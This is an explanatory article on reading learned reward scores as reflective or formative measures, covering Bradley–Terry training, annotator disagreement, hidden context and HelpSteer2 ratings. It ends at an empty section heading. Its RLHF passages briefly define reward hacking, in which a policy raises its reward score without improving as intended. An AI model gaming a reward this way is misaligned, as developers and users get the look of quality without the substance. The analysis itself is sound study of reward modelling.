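# Reflective and Formative Readings of Learned Reward Scores

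## Reward scores and the two kinds of measurement model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, the reward score, to an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that responses with high scores become more likely. But a good response should be correct, helpful, harmless, clear and no longer than necessary. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture, describes the reward model as compressing helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other features into a single number.

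Measurement theory, the study of how observations such as test answers relate to what people want to measure, offers two readings of a reward score. On the reflective reading, each response has a single underlying quality that causes people's judgments of the response, and the score estimates that quality. On the formative reading, the score is a composite of attributes such as correctness and harmlessness, and its meaning depends on which attributes it includes and how they are weighted. One practical difference is that low agreement between attributes is a warning sign on the reflective reading but not on the formative one.

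### From judgments to training

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first take a language model that can already produce fluent text and train it further on good answers that people have written. They then ask annotators to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, the user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second response, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious, and the choice alone does not show which of these differences led to it.

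The reward model is often a language model too. Developers replace its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a component that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response in each pair tends to receive the higher score. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response over the other depends only on the difference between their scores.

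In the last stage, the reward model replaces the annotators. The policy, the model that developers want to improve, generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues explain that reward models are imperfect, and that without this restraint the policy may exploit their weaknesses. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a policy raises its score without improving in the way the score was meant to track.

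Some of the judgments can come from a language model instead of people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early system whose developers combined human judgments of helpfulness with a language model's judgments of harmlessness.

Liu and colleagues describe the reward in reflective terms, as an unobserved measure of a response's quality that statisticians infer from the comparisons. The arithmetic inside a reward model looks more formative. In their simple version, the score is a weighted sum of the features in the model's internal representation of the text (4,096 features in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), with no error term. But these features are not attributes like correctness, and every estimate comes from some formula. What the score stands for therefore depends on the observations behind it and how they relate to it, not on how it is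 computed.

### The reflective model

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from things they do observe. The observed variables are its indicators. In a reflective model the latent variable causes the indicators. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Avoiding measurement dogma*, give the example of a set of thermometers: the temperature of the surrounding air moves all of them, and apart from that they differ only by random error. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, writes the model for standardized indicators as

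xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here η (eta) is the latent variable and xᵢ is the reading on indicator i. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly the indicator responds to η, and εᵢ (epsilon) is the error specific to that indicator.

The equation can be tested against data. Suppose that η and the indicators all have a variance of 1, and that the errors are unrelated to η and to one another. The covariance of two indicators is the covariance of λ₁η + ε₁ with λ₂η + ε₂. Every term that contains an error drops out, which leaves λ₁λ₂ times the variance of η, or λ₁λ₂. Since the variances are 1, this is also the correlation. Two indicators with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 must therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a large sample shows a correlation of 0.1, something in the model is wrong. VanderWeele notes that researchers often, but not always, make this assumption about errors. It can fail when, for example,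 two thermometers in the same patch of sun share an error, which makes them agree more closely than their loadings imply.

With four indicators the restrictions become tighter. Suppose the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation between the first two indicators, multiplied by the correlation between the last two, is 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. Any other pairing also gives 0.168, because each product contains every loading exactly once. If the four indicators reflect one latent variable, the differences between these products should all be zero. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) describes a statistical test of whether the differences depart from zero by more than chance would allow.

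Reflective indicators are also interchangeable. Rigdon and colleagues argue that someone who knows the long-run average of one thermometer under given conditions does not need to look at another. Extra thermometers only help to average out error. If three thermometers each have a loading of 0.7, their mean correlates with the temperature at 0.86. With two, the correlation falls to 0.81, but their mean still measures temperature. Depression questionnaires are different, because a clinician who knew a patient's true answer to a question about sleep would still want the answer to a question about suicide, even though the two correlate. Rigdon and colleagues think that many item sets in marketing and social science resemble the questionnaire more than the thermometers, and that researchers treat them as reflective by default.

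### The formative model

Social scientists often determine a person's socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. When someone loses a well-paid job, their status falls because their income and occupation have changed. It would be odd to suppose that the status fell first and dragged the income down with it. In a formative model the indicators cause or make up the variable:

η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ

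The weights γᵢ (gamma) give the contribution of each indicator, and ζ (zeta) stands for everything else that determines η. If ζ = 0, η is exactly the weighted sum of its indicators and is called a composite.

For Bollen and Bauldry, the error term is only part of the difference. When they include ζ, they treat the indicators as causes of something that exists apart from the indicators. The weights are then causal effects, which a researcher can get wrong, and they should stay the same whichever consequence of η the researcher studies. A composite is a convenience whose weights may be fixed in advance or tuned to predict some outcome, and a different outcome may call for different weights. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, doubt that even the causal version should be called measurement.

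The formative equation does not restrict how the indicators correlate, because a weighted sum can be computed whether its inputs rise together or move in opposite directions. In *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, Jarvis gives the example of a researcher who measures how much sales contact a customer has with an insurance agent by counting attempts to persuade the customer to keep the current policy, enlarge it or switch to a new type. An agent who urges one of these will probably not urge the others. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic that rises with the agreement among indicators, therefore does not indicate the quality of a formative set. A researcher who uses it to remove the items that agree least may remove part of what the scale was meant to measure.

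Dropping an indicator matters more here than with thermometers, where another thermometer can replace the missing one. Suppose a composite gives equal weight to income, education and occupation, and, for simplicity, that the three are standardized and uncorrelated. Without income, the new composite correlates with the old one at 0.82, and no amount of further data on education and occupation can make up for the loss. A well-educated clergyman on a small salary moves up the ranking and a rich shopkeeper who left school early moves down, because the composite now measures something else. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) asks anyone who designs a measure to consider whether leaving out an indicator would make the score less precise or change what it measures.

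Testing these predictions can give stronger evidence against the reflective model than for it. Weak or negative correlations among indicators that should all rise with η count against the model, but strong correlations can have other explanations. Income, education and occupation tend to correlate, but Rigdon and colleagues point out that this is not because socioeconomic status causes all three. Kruasom adds that shared wording or a common method of data collection can also make indicators correlate.

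VanderWeele goes further and argues that a good fit to the correlations is no evidence about whether the latent variable has any effects of its own. Outcomes are more informative. If a single η affects an outcome, an indicator with a sizeable loading or weight should be associated with that outcome. His example is an index of social integration in a study of 76,362 nurses. The most integrated quarter had a lower risk of coronary heart disease than the least integrated, with a hazard ratio of 0.79. But of the index's four components, only frequent attendance at religious services showed an association, with a ratio of 0.82. The ratios for friends, marriage and community groups were all close to 1. The associations may still reflect confounding, but they make it unlikely that a single quantity called social integration accounts for the results.

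The failure of a reflective model does not establish a formative one. The indicators may influence each other directly, for example, or their relation to the construct may not be linear. Rigdon and colleagues regard the habit of concluding "formative" from "not reflective" as almost as harmful as assuming reflective models everywhere.

### Responses in the place of test-takers

Both models come from fields where researchers measure people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply them to machine learning in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Their appendix gives the two equations above with an intercept added to each and an error term added to the formative one. They study how language models are evaluated, so the language model is the test-taker and the questions of a test or benchmark are the items. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, contains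 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A plain average therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, and Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence.

Other work on evaluation also uses reflective models. *AI Cartography* (2026) fits them to the answers of more than 4,200 language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats several mathematics benchmarks as possible indicators of one mathematical ability, which implies that a language model that scores above average on one should score above average on the rest.

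A reward score measures a single response to a prompt. The response takes the place of the test-taker, and annotators' judgments or attribute ratings of it take the place of the test items.

| Setting | In the place of the test-taker | In the place of the items | Possible latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| School examination | A pupil | Exam questions | Knowledge of the subject |
| Benchmark | A language model | Benchmark questions | An ability, such as mathematical reasoning |
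| Reward scoring | A response to a prompt | Judgments or attribute ratings | Quality of the response |

A reward score applies to a single response, so the relevant correlations are those across responses, such as the correlation between accuracy and conciseness. These could well differ from the correlations across language models. For example, even if more accurate models are also more concise, the most thorough responses from a single model may be the most long-winded.

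Sühr and colleagues do not discuss reward models, and researchers who build them seldom use the words "reflective" and "formative". One therefore has to infer which reading suits a particular reward score from the system's design and data.

### Attributes as causes, judgments as effects

In reward modelling, the two readings often apply to different indicators, in which case they do not conflict. Bollen and Bauldry recommend imagining a change in an indicator and asking whether the latent variable would change too, then imagining the reverse. Suppose an editor corrects a false date in a response. The response becomes more correct and therefore better overall, while its clarity and tone stay the same. Correctness is a cause of overall quality here, which is the formative pattern. Now suppose the response has become better overall, for whatever reason. Annotators who compare it with a rival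 should each be more likely to choose it. Their judgments are effects of its quality, which is the reflective pattern.

A model that contains both is called a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It consists of two equations:

η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ

yⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ

In this application the x's are attributes and the y's are overall judgments. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives a close parallel from the workplace. It treats task performance, dedication and cooperation with colleagues, which are facets of job performance, as its causes, and agreement with the statement "overall, this employee performs the job well" as an effect.

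Bollen and Bauldry show how much can depend on the distinction, using 483 Americans' answers to five survey questions about health. Three questions asked about events: an illness that required a doctor in the past year, a period of hospitalization or disability in the same year, and a similar period in the four years before. The other two asked respondents to judge how good their health was and how satisfied they were with it. The two judgments correlated at 0.56. The answers about events showed no such pattern, and the two about hospitalization or disability even correlated negatively, at −0.23.

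A model that treated all five answers as effects of perceived health fitted badly, with a chi-square (a measure of misfit) of 61.4 on 5 degrees of freedom. The MIMIC model, which treated the events as causes and the verdicts as effects, fitted well, with a chi-square of 1.7 on 2 degrees of freedom. A third model, which combined the events into a composite, fitted worst. In the MIMIC model, the variance of ζ was clearly above zero, so the three events did not fully determine how healthy people think they are.

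In reward modeling, the x's are usually ratings rather than plain facts about a response. An annotator who likes a response may mark it up on every attribute, which psychologists call a halo effect. To the extent that this happens, the overall impression causes the attribute ratings, and they behave more like reflective indicators. The verdict may also be more complicated than a weighted sum of the attributes. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, represents a judge's verdict as a linear combination of its judgments on separate attributes for simplicity. It notes that judges may weigh attributes differently from one query to the next, or rely on interactions among them.

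The reflective half of the model also assumes that all annotators respond to the same η. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three assumptions behind RLHF: people have preferences about responses, the annotation task captures them, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal. They find these plausible when one response is clearly better, but much less so for questions of value. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the formative equation, these annotators use different weights, and an average of their verdicts may correspond to weights that neither would accept.

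Some answers may express no preference at all. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large change if, as the simple reflective account implies, the filtering should remove little besides noise.

### Estimating the weights

A developer who has only ratings of correctness, clarity and tone for ten thousand responses cannot estimate the weights of a formative model with an error term, and a larger sample would not help. Nobody observes η, and it appears only in the equation that defines it. For any weights and any variance of ζ, some η satisfies that equation with the same ratings. Statisticians say that such a model is not identified. Bollen and Bauldry state the general rule that a latent variable with causal indicators and no observed effects is virtually never identified.

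One observed effect is enough to recover the weights. Suppose that an annotator also gives each response an overall mark, y₁ = η + ε₁, where fixing the loading at 1 puts η on the same scale as the mark. Substituting the formative equation for η gives

y₁ = Σγᵢxᵢ + (ζ + ε₁)

This is an ordinary regression of the overall mark on the attributes, and its coefficients are the weights. However, the two error terms cannot be separated using these data. If the attributes account for 60% of the variation in the marks, the other 40% may be annotator carelessness, real quality that the list of attributes leaves out, or a mix of the two.

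A second overall mark from a different annotator lets the developer tell the omitted causes of quality from the noise in the marking, provided the two annotators' errors are unrelated. The second mark is y₂ = λ₂η + ε₂, and the developer regresses it on the attributes as well. The coefficients should be λ₂ times those of the first regression, which gives λ₂ and, if there is more than one attribute, a check on the model. The attributes leave ζ + ε₁ unexplained in the first mark and λ₂ζ + ε₂ in the second. Because the errors are unrelated, the covariance of these unexplained parts is λ₂ times the variance of ζ.

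The condition on the errors is hard to meet. If both annotators prefer long responses for reasons unrelated to quality, and length is not among the attributes, their shared bias will enter the estimate of ζ and be counted as quality.

A composite avoids these difficulties because it has no ζ. A developer can decide that correctness counts twice as much as clarity, and the score follows from the ratings without estimation. The ratings may still contain error, and Kruasom stresses that a scoring rule alone does not establish what the score means. Correlations among the attributes cannot show that the developer chose the right weights. Justifying the weights requires an argument about what the score is for, or a comparison with overall judgments, which reintroduces an observed effect.

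## A single score learned from pairwise choices

The reward model behind InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI derived from GPT-3, is the usual template for a single reward score. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The six-billion-parameter reward model learned from such pairs for about 33,000 prompts.

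### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Let r_A and r_B be the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the probability of choosing A is 0.77. The difference is also the logarithm of the odds. Here e^1.2 is about 3.3, and odds of 3.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.77.

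Training adjusts the network to make the average of this loss over all pairs as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the annotator chose A, the loss for this pair is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the annotator chose B, which the model gave a probability of 0.23, the loss is 1.46. Each choice of A pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.23, and each choice of B pushes them together with a strength of 0.77. When 77 out of 100 annotators choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.2. If 90 choose A, the gap grows to log 9, or 2.2.

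The gap between the scores of A and B therefore depends on how often people choose A, which can differ from how much better they think it is. Suppose that A corrects a misplaced comma in B, and every annotator notices and chooses A. Fitting the scores to these choices then increases the gap without limit, although nobody thinks the comma matters much.

### What the score could estimate

The network's output, the quantity in annotators' minds, and the quality of the response are three different things, though they are easy to confuse. The network computes its output after the annotators have chosen, and often for responses that no annotator has seen, so the output cannot have caused their choices. Under the reflective reading, the output estimates what did cause them. Similarly, the average of several thermometer readings can be a good estimate of the temperature that caused the readings,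 even though the average did not cause them.

Annotators may also value different qualities from the ones developers want. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their annotators did not write the prompts and so might misjudge what a user wanted. The researchers also told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, even when a request was potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about these. A reward score could therefore estimate the training judgments perfectly and still predict the final ones poorly, which makes reward hacking possible.

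### What the reflective reading assumes

One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model assumes that an annotator forms an impression U = r + ε of each response and picks the one with the higher U. The errors ε are independent and follow a fixed bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. This model is close to the reflective equation for thermometers, with r as the latent variable and choices as its indicators. It requires that a single dimension is enough, that choices are independent given the scores, and that r means the same thing for every annotator.

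Assuming one dimension has testable consequences. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the log odds must add up, so 84% should prefer A to C. Real majorities may not even be transitive. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, stress that such cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent.

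The comparisons in InstructGPT's data were not independent. An annotator who likes long answers will favor them in all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine, so the pairs share a bias. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all pairs from a ranking together, which improved predictions on new data but did not remove the annotator's taste from the pairs.

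Some variants of the model relax the assumption that annotators are identical. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one in which annotator u prefers A with probability σ(γᵤ(r_A − r_B)), where γᵤ works like a loading. With a score gap of 1.2, an annotator with γᵤ = 2 chooses A 92% of the time, and one with γᵤ = 0.5 only 65% of the time. This allows some annotators to be more reliable than others, but all of them still respond to the same r, so it does not help when annotators consistently look for different things.

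### A scale without a zero

Pairwise choices do not determine the scores uniquely. Take any function f(x) of the prompt x and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. The difference between two responses becomes

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same amount f(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Scores of 1.5 and 0.3 fit the data exactly as well as 101.5 and 100.3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, calls this a well-known problem of under-specification. It also shows that the choice of f(x) does not affect the best policy under the usual training objective with a KL penalty.

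The comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so they do not determine the offset that the network gives each prompt's scores. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for some tax advice therefore do not show that the poem is the better response. Ouyang and colleagues shift all scores so that answers written by their annotators average zero, but a single constant cannot settle a separate offset for each prompt. Even if the reflective reading is right, the comparisons measure a response's quality only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

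The Bradley–Terry model fixes the size of the noise in annotators' choices in advance, and that noise sets the unit of the scale. If 84% of annotators choose response A over response B when they hurry and 95% do when they take their time, the gap between the two scores rises from 1.7 to 2.9, although neither response has changed. A small gap can mean either that two responses are almost equally good or that people disagree strongly about them.

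Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to separate these cases. Their model gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much its value varies. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Pairwise choices alone cannot determine these quantities either, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by ten, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

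The solution is to add two anchor labels for individual responses. These record whether the value of a response exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂, which roughly sorts responses into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

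Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the first with probability 0.93 and the second with probability 0.69. The z-values are about 1.5 and 0.5, so the mean r and the standard deviation s are both about 2. A less divisive response with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 would pass with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.84. Because the thresholds are the same for all prompts, the anchors also remove the freedom to add f(x).

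Existing datasets seldom contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues construct them from the scores of another reward model or from an AI judge. The resulting models did better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences. But the scale is only as meaningful as its source. If the other reward model learned from pairs alone, its offsets between prompts are arbitrary, and the anchors carry them into the new model. The AI judge rates several dimensions of quality, and the researchers combine these ratings in a weighted sum, so a composite sets the zero and the unit of a supposedly latent value.

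### Do annotators have stable preferences?

InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, this would imply a split of about 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. Every annotator might lean toward the same response but choose the other 16% of the time, or 84% of annotators might firmly prefer one response and 16% firmly prefer the other. Both would produce the same score gap, but only the first fits the idea of a single quality measured with noise. Telling them apart requires having the same annotators judge the same comparisons again.

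Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of this kind.

| Check | What changes between the two judgments | What inconsistency may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | No real preference |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A preference constructed on the spot |
| Order | Which response comes first | A choice made with little thought |
| Cross-item | The item, but not the value at stake | No coherent position, or one that is still forming |

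The researchers apply the temporal check to PRISM, where some annotators scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 such cases, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points out of 100. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes, meaning answers with no real preference behind them, and 14 to be constructed preferences. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference.

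For the framing check, Ghafouri and colleagues use *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The equivalence of one pair is debatable, because both prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app but only one rules out exploiting it.

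To see how inconsistency affects the overall verdict, the researchers then measured how much each annotator's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. The paper describes this as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators. But if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

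The finding that filtering flips 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from simulated panels of five annotators, where a prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, panels of only the more consistent annotators gave a different label from full-pool panels for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of only the less consistent ones did so for 11. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% probably combines the two. Flips should also be rarer in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

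The 13-point difference seems to count against the simple reflective account, in which inconsistency is only noise. But the measure of inconsistency may partly capture how closely annotators read. Prompts on one theme range from mild to severe, and an annotator who distinguishes between them will give more varied ratings than one who marks everything about weapons as harmful. The closer reader may therefore look both less consistent and more permissive.

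It is also unclear how much of the difference would appear in pairwise data. If one annotator rates everything 13 points lower than another, both still make the same choice between any two items. Annotators who order the items differently are a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, and PluriHarms contains some evidence of such differences too. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits affected how strongly they responded to particular kinds of content. Political affiliation, for instance, changed how much weight they gave to harm to children. These effects were small, while prompt features alone explained 27% of the variation in ratings.

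### When "helpful" means different things

An annotator can pass every consistency check and still measure something other than what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who understand "helpful" differently may each apply their own definition consistently. Psychologists call a measure invariant if it works the same way in different groups, so that people who see the same amount of the quality give the same answers. Ratings of helpfulness don't meet this condition when annotators define the word differently.

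The remedy depends on why people disagree. Developers should first rewrite the instructions if people understand the question differently, but might train separate reward models for different users if people understand it in the same way and want different things. To tell these cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators or testing whether the structure of their judgments differs between groups. The annotator-specific parameter γᵤ would not help much, because someone with an unusual but firmly held definition would be scored as unreliable, or even as reliably wrong.

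### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what a reward model learns in such cases. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity, mood or understanding of "helpful".

Suppose 60% of annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and the rest take it to mean supportive. They compare a dense technical answer (A), a clear and friendly explanation (B), and a few words of comfort (C). The first group ranks them A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A. With unlimited data on every pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

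| Comparison | Share of annotators | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong share for every pair and ranks B above A, although most annotators prefer A. But it gets each response's average right. In both columns, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The averages match because of the loss, whose slope with respect to r_A is the sum, over A's opponents, of the predicted chance that A wins minus the observed share. At the minimum this slope is zero, so the predicted and observed averages must be equal. Since a higher score means a higher predicted average, the scores rank responses by how often they win against the others.

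That average is the Borda count, a voting rule. The equation behind the result is much older than RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace it back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Zermelo. They explain that the rule favors compromise candidates, whom many people find acceptable, over candidates with narrower but stronger support. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that reward learning also inherits the rule's known failures. One of them occurs here, since A would win a majority vote against either rival but does not get the highest score.

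The theorem applies to an idealized model that can give every response any score. Real networks use the same parameters for all responses, so their scores only approximate the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a linear final layer can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the correct order.

### Is there still a common cause?

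In this example, each group's choices have a common cause, which is the responses' informativeness in one group and their supportiveness in the other. The fitted score corresponds to neither. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is an average, over hidden contexts, of how highly a response ranks within each context. B beats half of the other responses in the first group and all of them in the second, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. This average is a composite in the strict sense, with groups of annotators instead of attributes as its components and the groups' sizes as its weights. The reward score ranks responses in the same order as this composite.

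The score also behaves like a composite. If a developer hires more annotators from the second group, B's lead over A grows, even though the responses and everyone's opinions stay the same. Removing C from the comparisons puts A ahead of B by 0.41, because A wins 60% of the time when only those two are left. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether C is in the dataset, whereas a room's temperature does not depend on which other rooms someone measures. In practice, language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of other responses.

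The winner also depends on how the developer handles the votes. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. The scores then follow a different voting rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats by majority. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the winner changes to A even though the annotators and their opinions are the same.

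None of this happens when people differ only by random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, the scores rank responses by their average value to annotators, so the choices still have something like a common cause. When hidden context affects responses differently, the scores can rank them very differently from their average value. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who do not need it and +20 to the 20% who do. Its average value is 3.2, but mentioning it loses 80% of comparisons and gets a score 1.39 lower than leaving it out. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from pairwise choices alone.

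To see how far real data depart from the benign case, the researchers tested a model that predicts a range of values for each response. In their dataset, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in value with training on only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. Mixing the two criteria therefore left much more of the variation for hidden context to explain. A second version of the model gave lower figures but the same pattern.

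The InstructGPT data look more favorable to a common cause. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. But all the annotators had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so they may have been unusually alike. The results show that the score generalizes to similar people, but they can't establish that those people all respond to one quality, because a composite would also predict new annotators well if each group contained a similar mix of opinions.

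### Signal in constructed preferences

A defender of reward models can accept that people often form their preferences on the spot and still regard their choices as informative. Ghafouri and colleagues largely agree. They regard a preference for A over B in 75% of contexts as weak but measurable, and they consider it defensible to train on it. The Bradley–Terry model would convert this preference into a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. The annotator who gave the answer about Kanye West 87 points and then 54 may have thought first of its balance and later of its evasiveness, both reasonable considerations.

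They object that the model treats other kinds of variation in the same way. Pure non-attitudes do limited damage. If a fifth of all choices are coin flips and the rest favor A by 84 to 16, A's share falls to 77% and the score gap shrinks from 1.66 to 1.22, but A stays ahead. Variation that follows the wording or position of a response is more dangerous, because the reward model only learns the bias more precisely as data are added. Developers can cancel the effect of position by randomizing the order, but confident wording is part of the response, so the network can learn a preference for it.

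Constructed preferences complicate the reflective reading even for a single annotator. The considerations that come to mind at a given moment are hidden context, so the score aggregates over one person's changing points of view just as it aggregates over different people. It estimates how often a response wins under the conditions in which annotators judged it. If new instructions make annotators think of accuracy before tone, the scores can change even though the responses and the annotators are the same.

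## HelpSteer2: five attribute ratings of the same response

A pairwise choice records which response an annotator preferred, but not why. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, annotators rated several attributes of each response separately. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) presents 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. At least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

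Correctness covers completeness as well as factual accuracy. Coherence means clarity and consistency, complexity is how sophisticated the language is, and verbosity is how wordy the response is for the prompt. The guidelines call helpfulness an "overall quality rating". A MIMIC model would therefore treat helpfulness as an overall judgment and the other four attributes as possible causes of what it measures. A purely reflective model would treat all five ratings as effects of one underlying quality.

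### How far annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Their version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The table also gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in the original *HelpSteer* dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built from 37,120 responses with one annotator each.

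| Attribute | Agreement in HelpSteer2, first round | Agreement in HelpSteer2, final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

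The final agreement on helpfulness is high, as the reflective reading would predict, but some of it comes from selection. When annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response, and only the three ratings in closest agreement stayed in the data. The data vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations. They filter out careful annotators with an unusual idea of helpfulness as well as careless ones.

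The last filter was based only on helpfulness ratings. It raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791 and agreement on correctness almost as much, from 0.715 to 0.793, but hardly changed agreement on complexity. Annotators who disagreed about a response's helpfulness evidently tended to disagree about its correctness too.

### A test of the one-factor model

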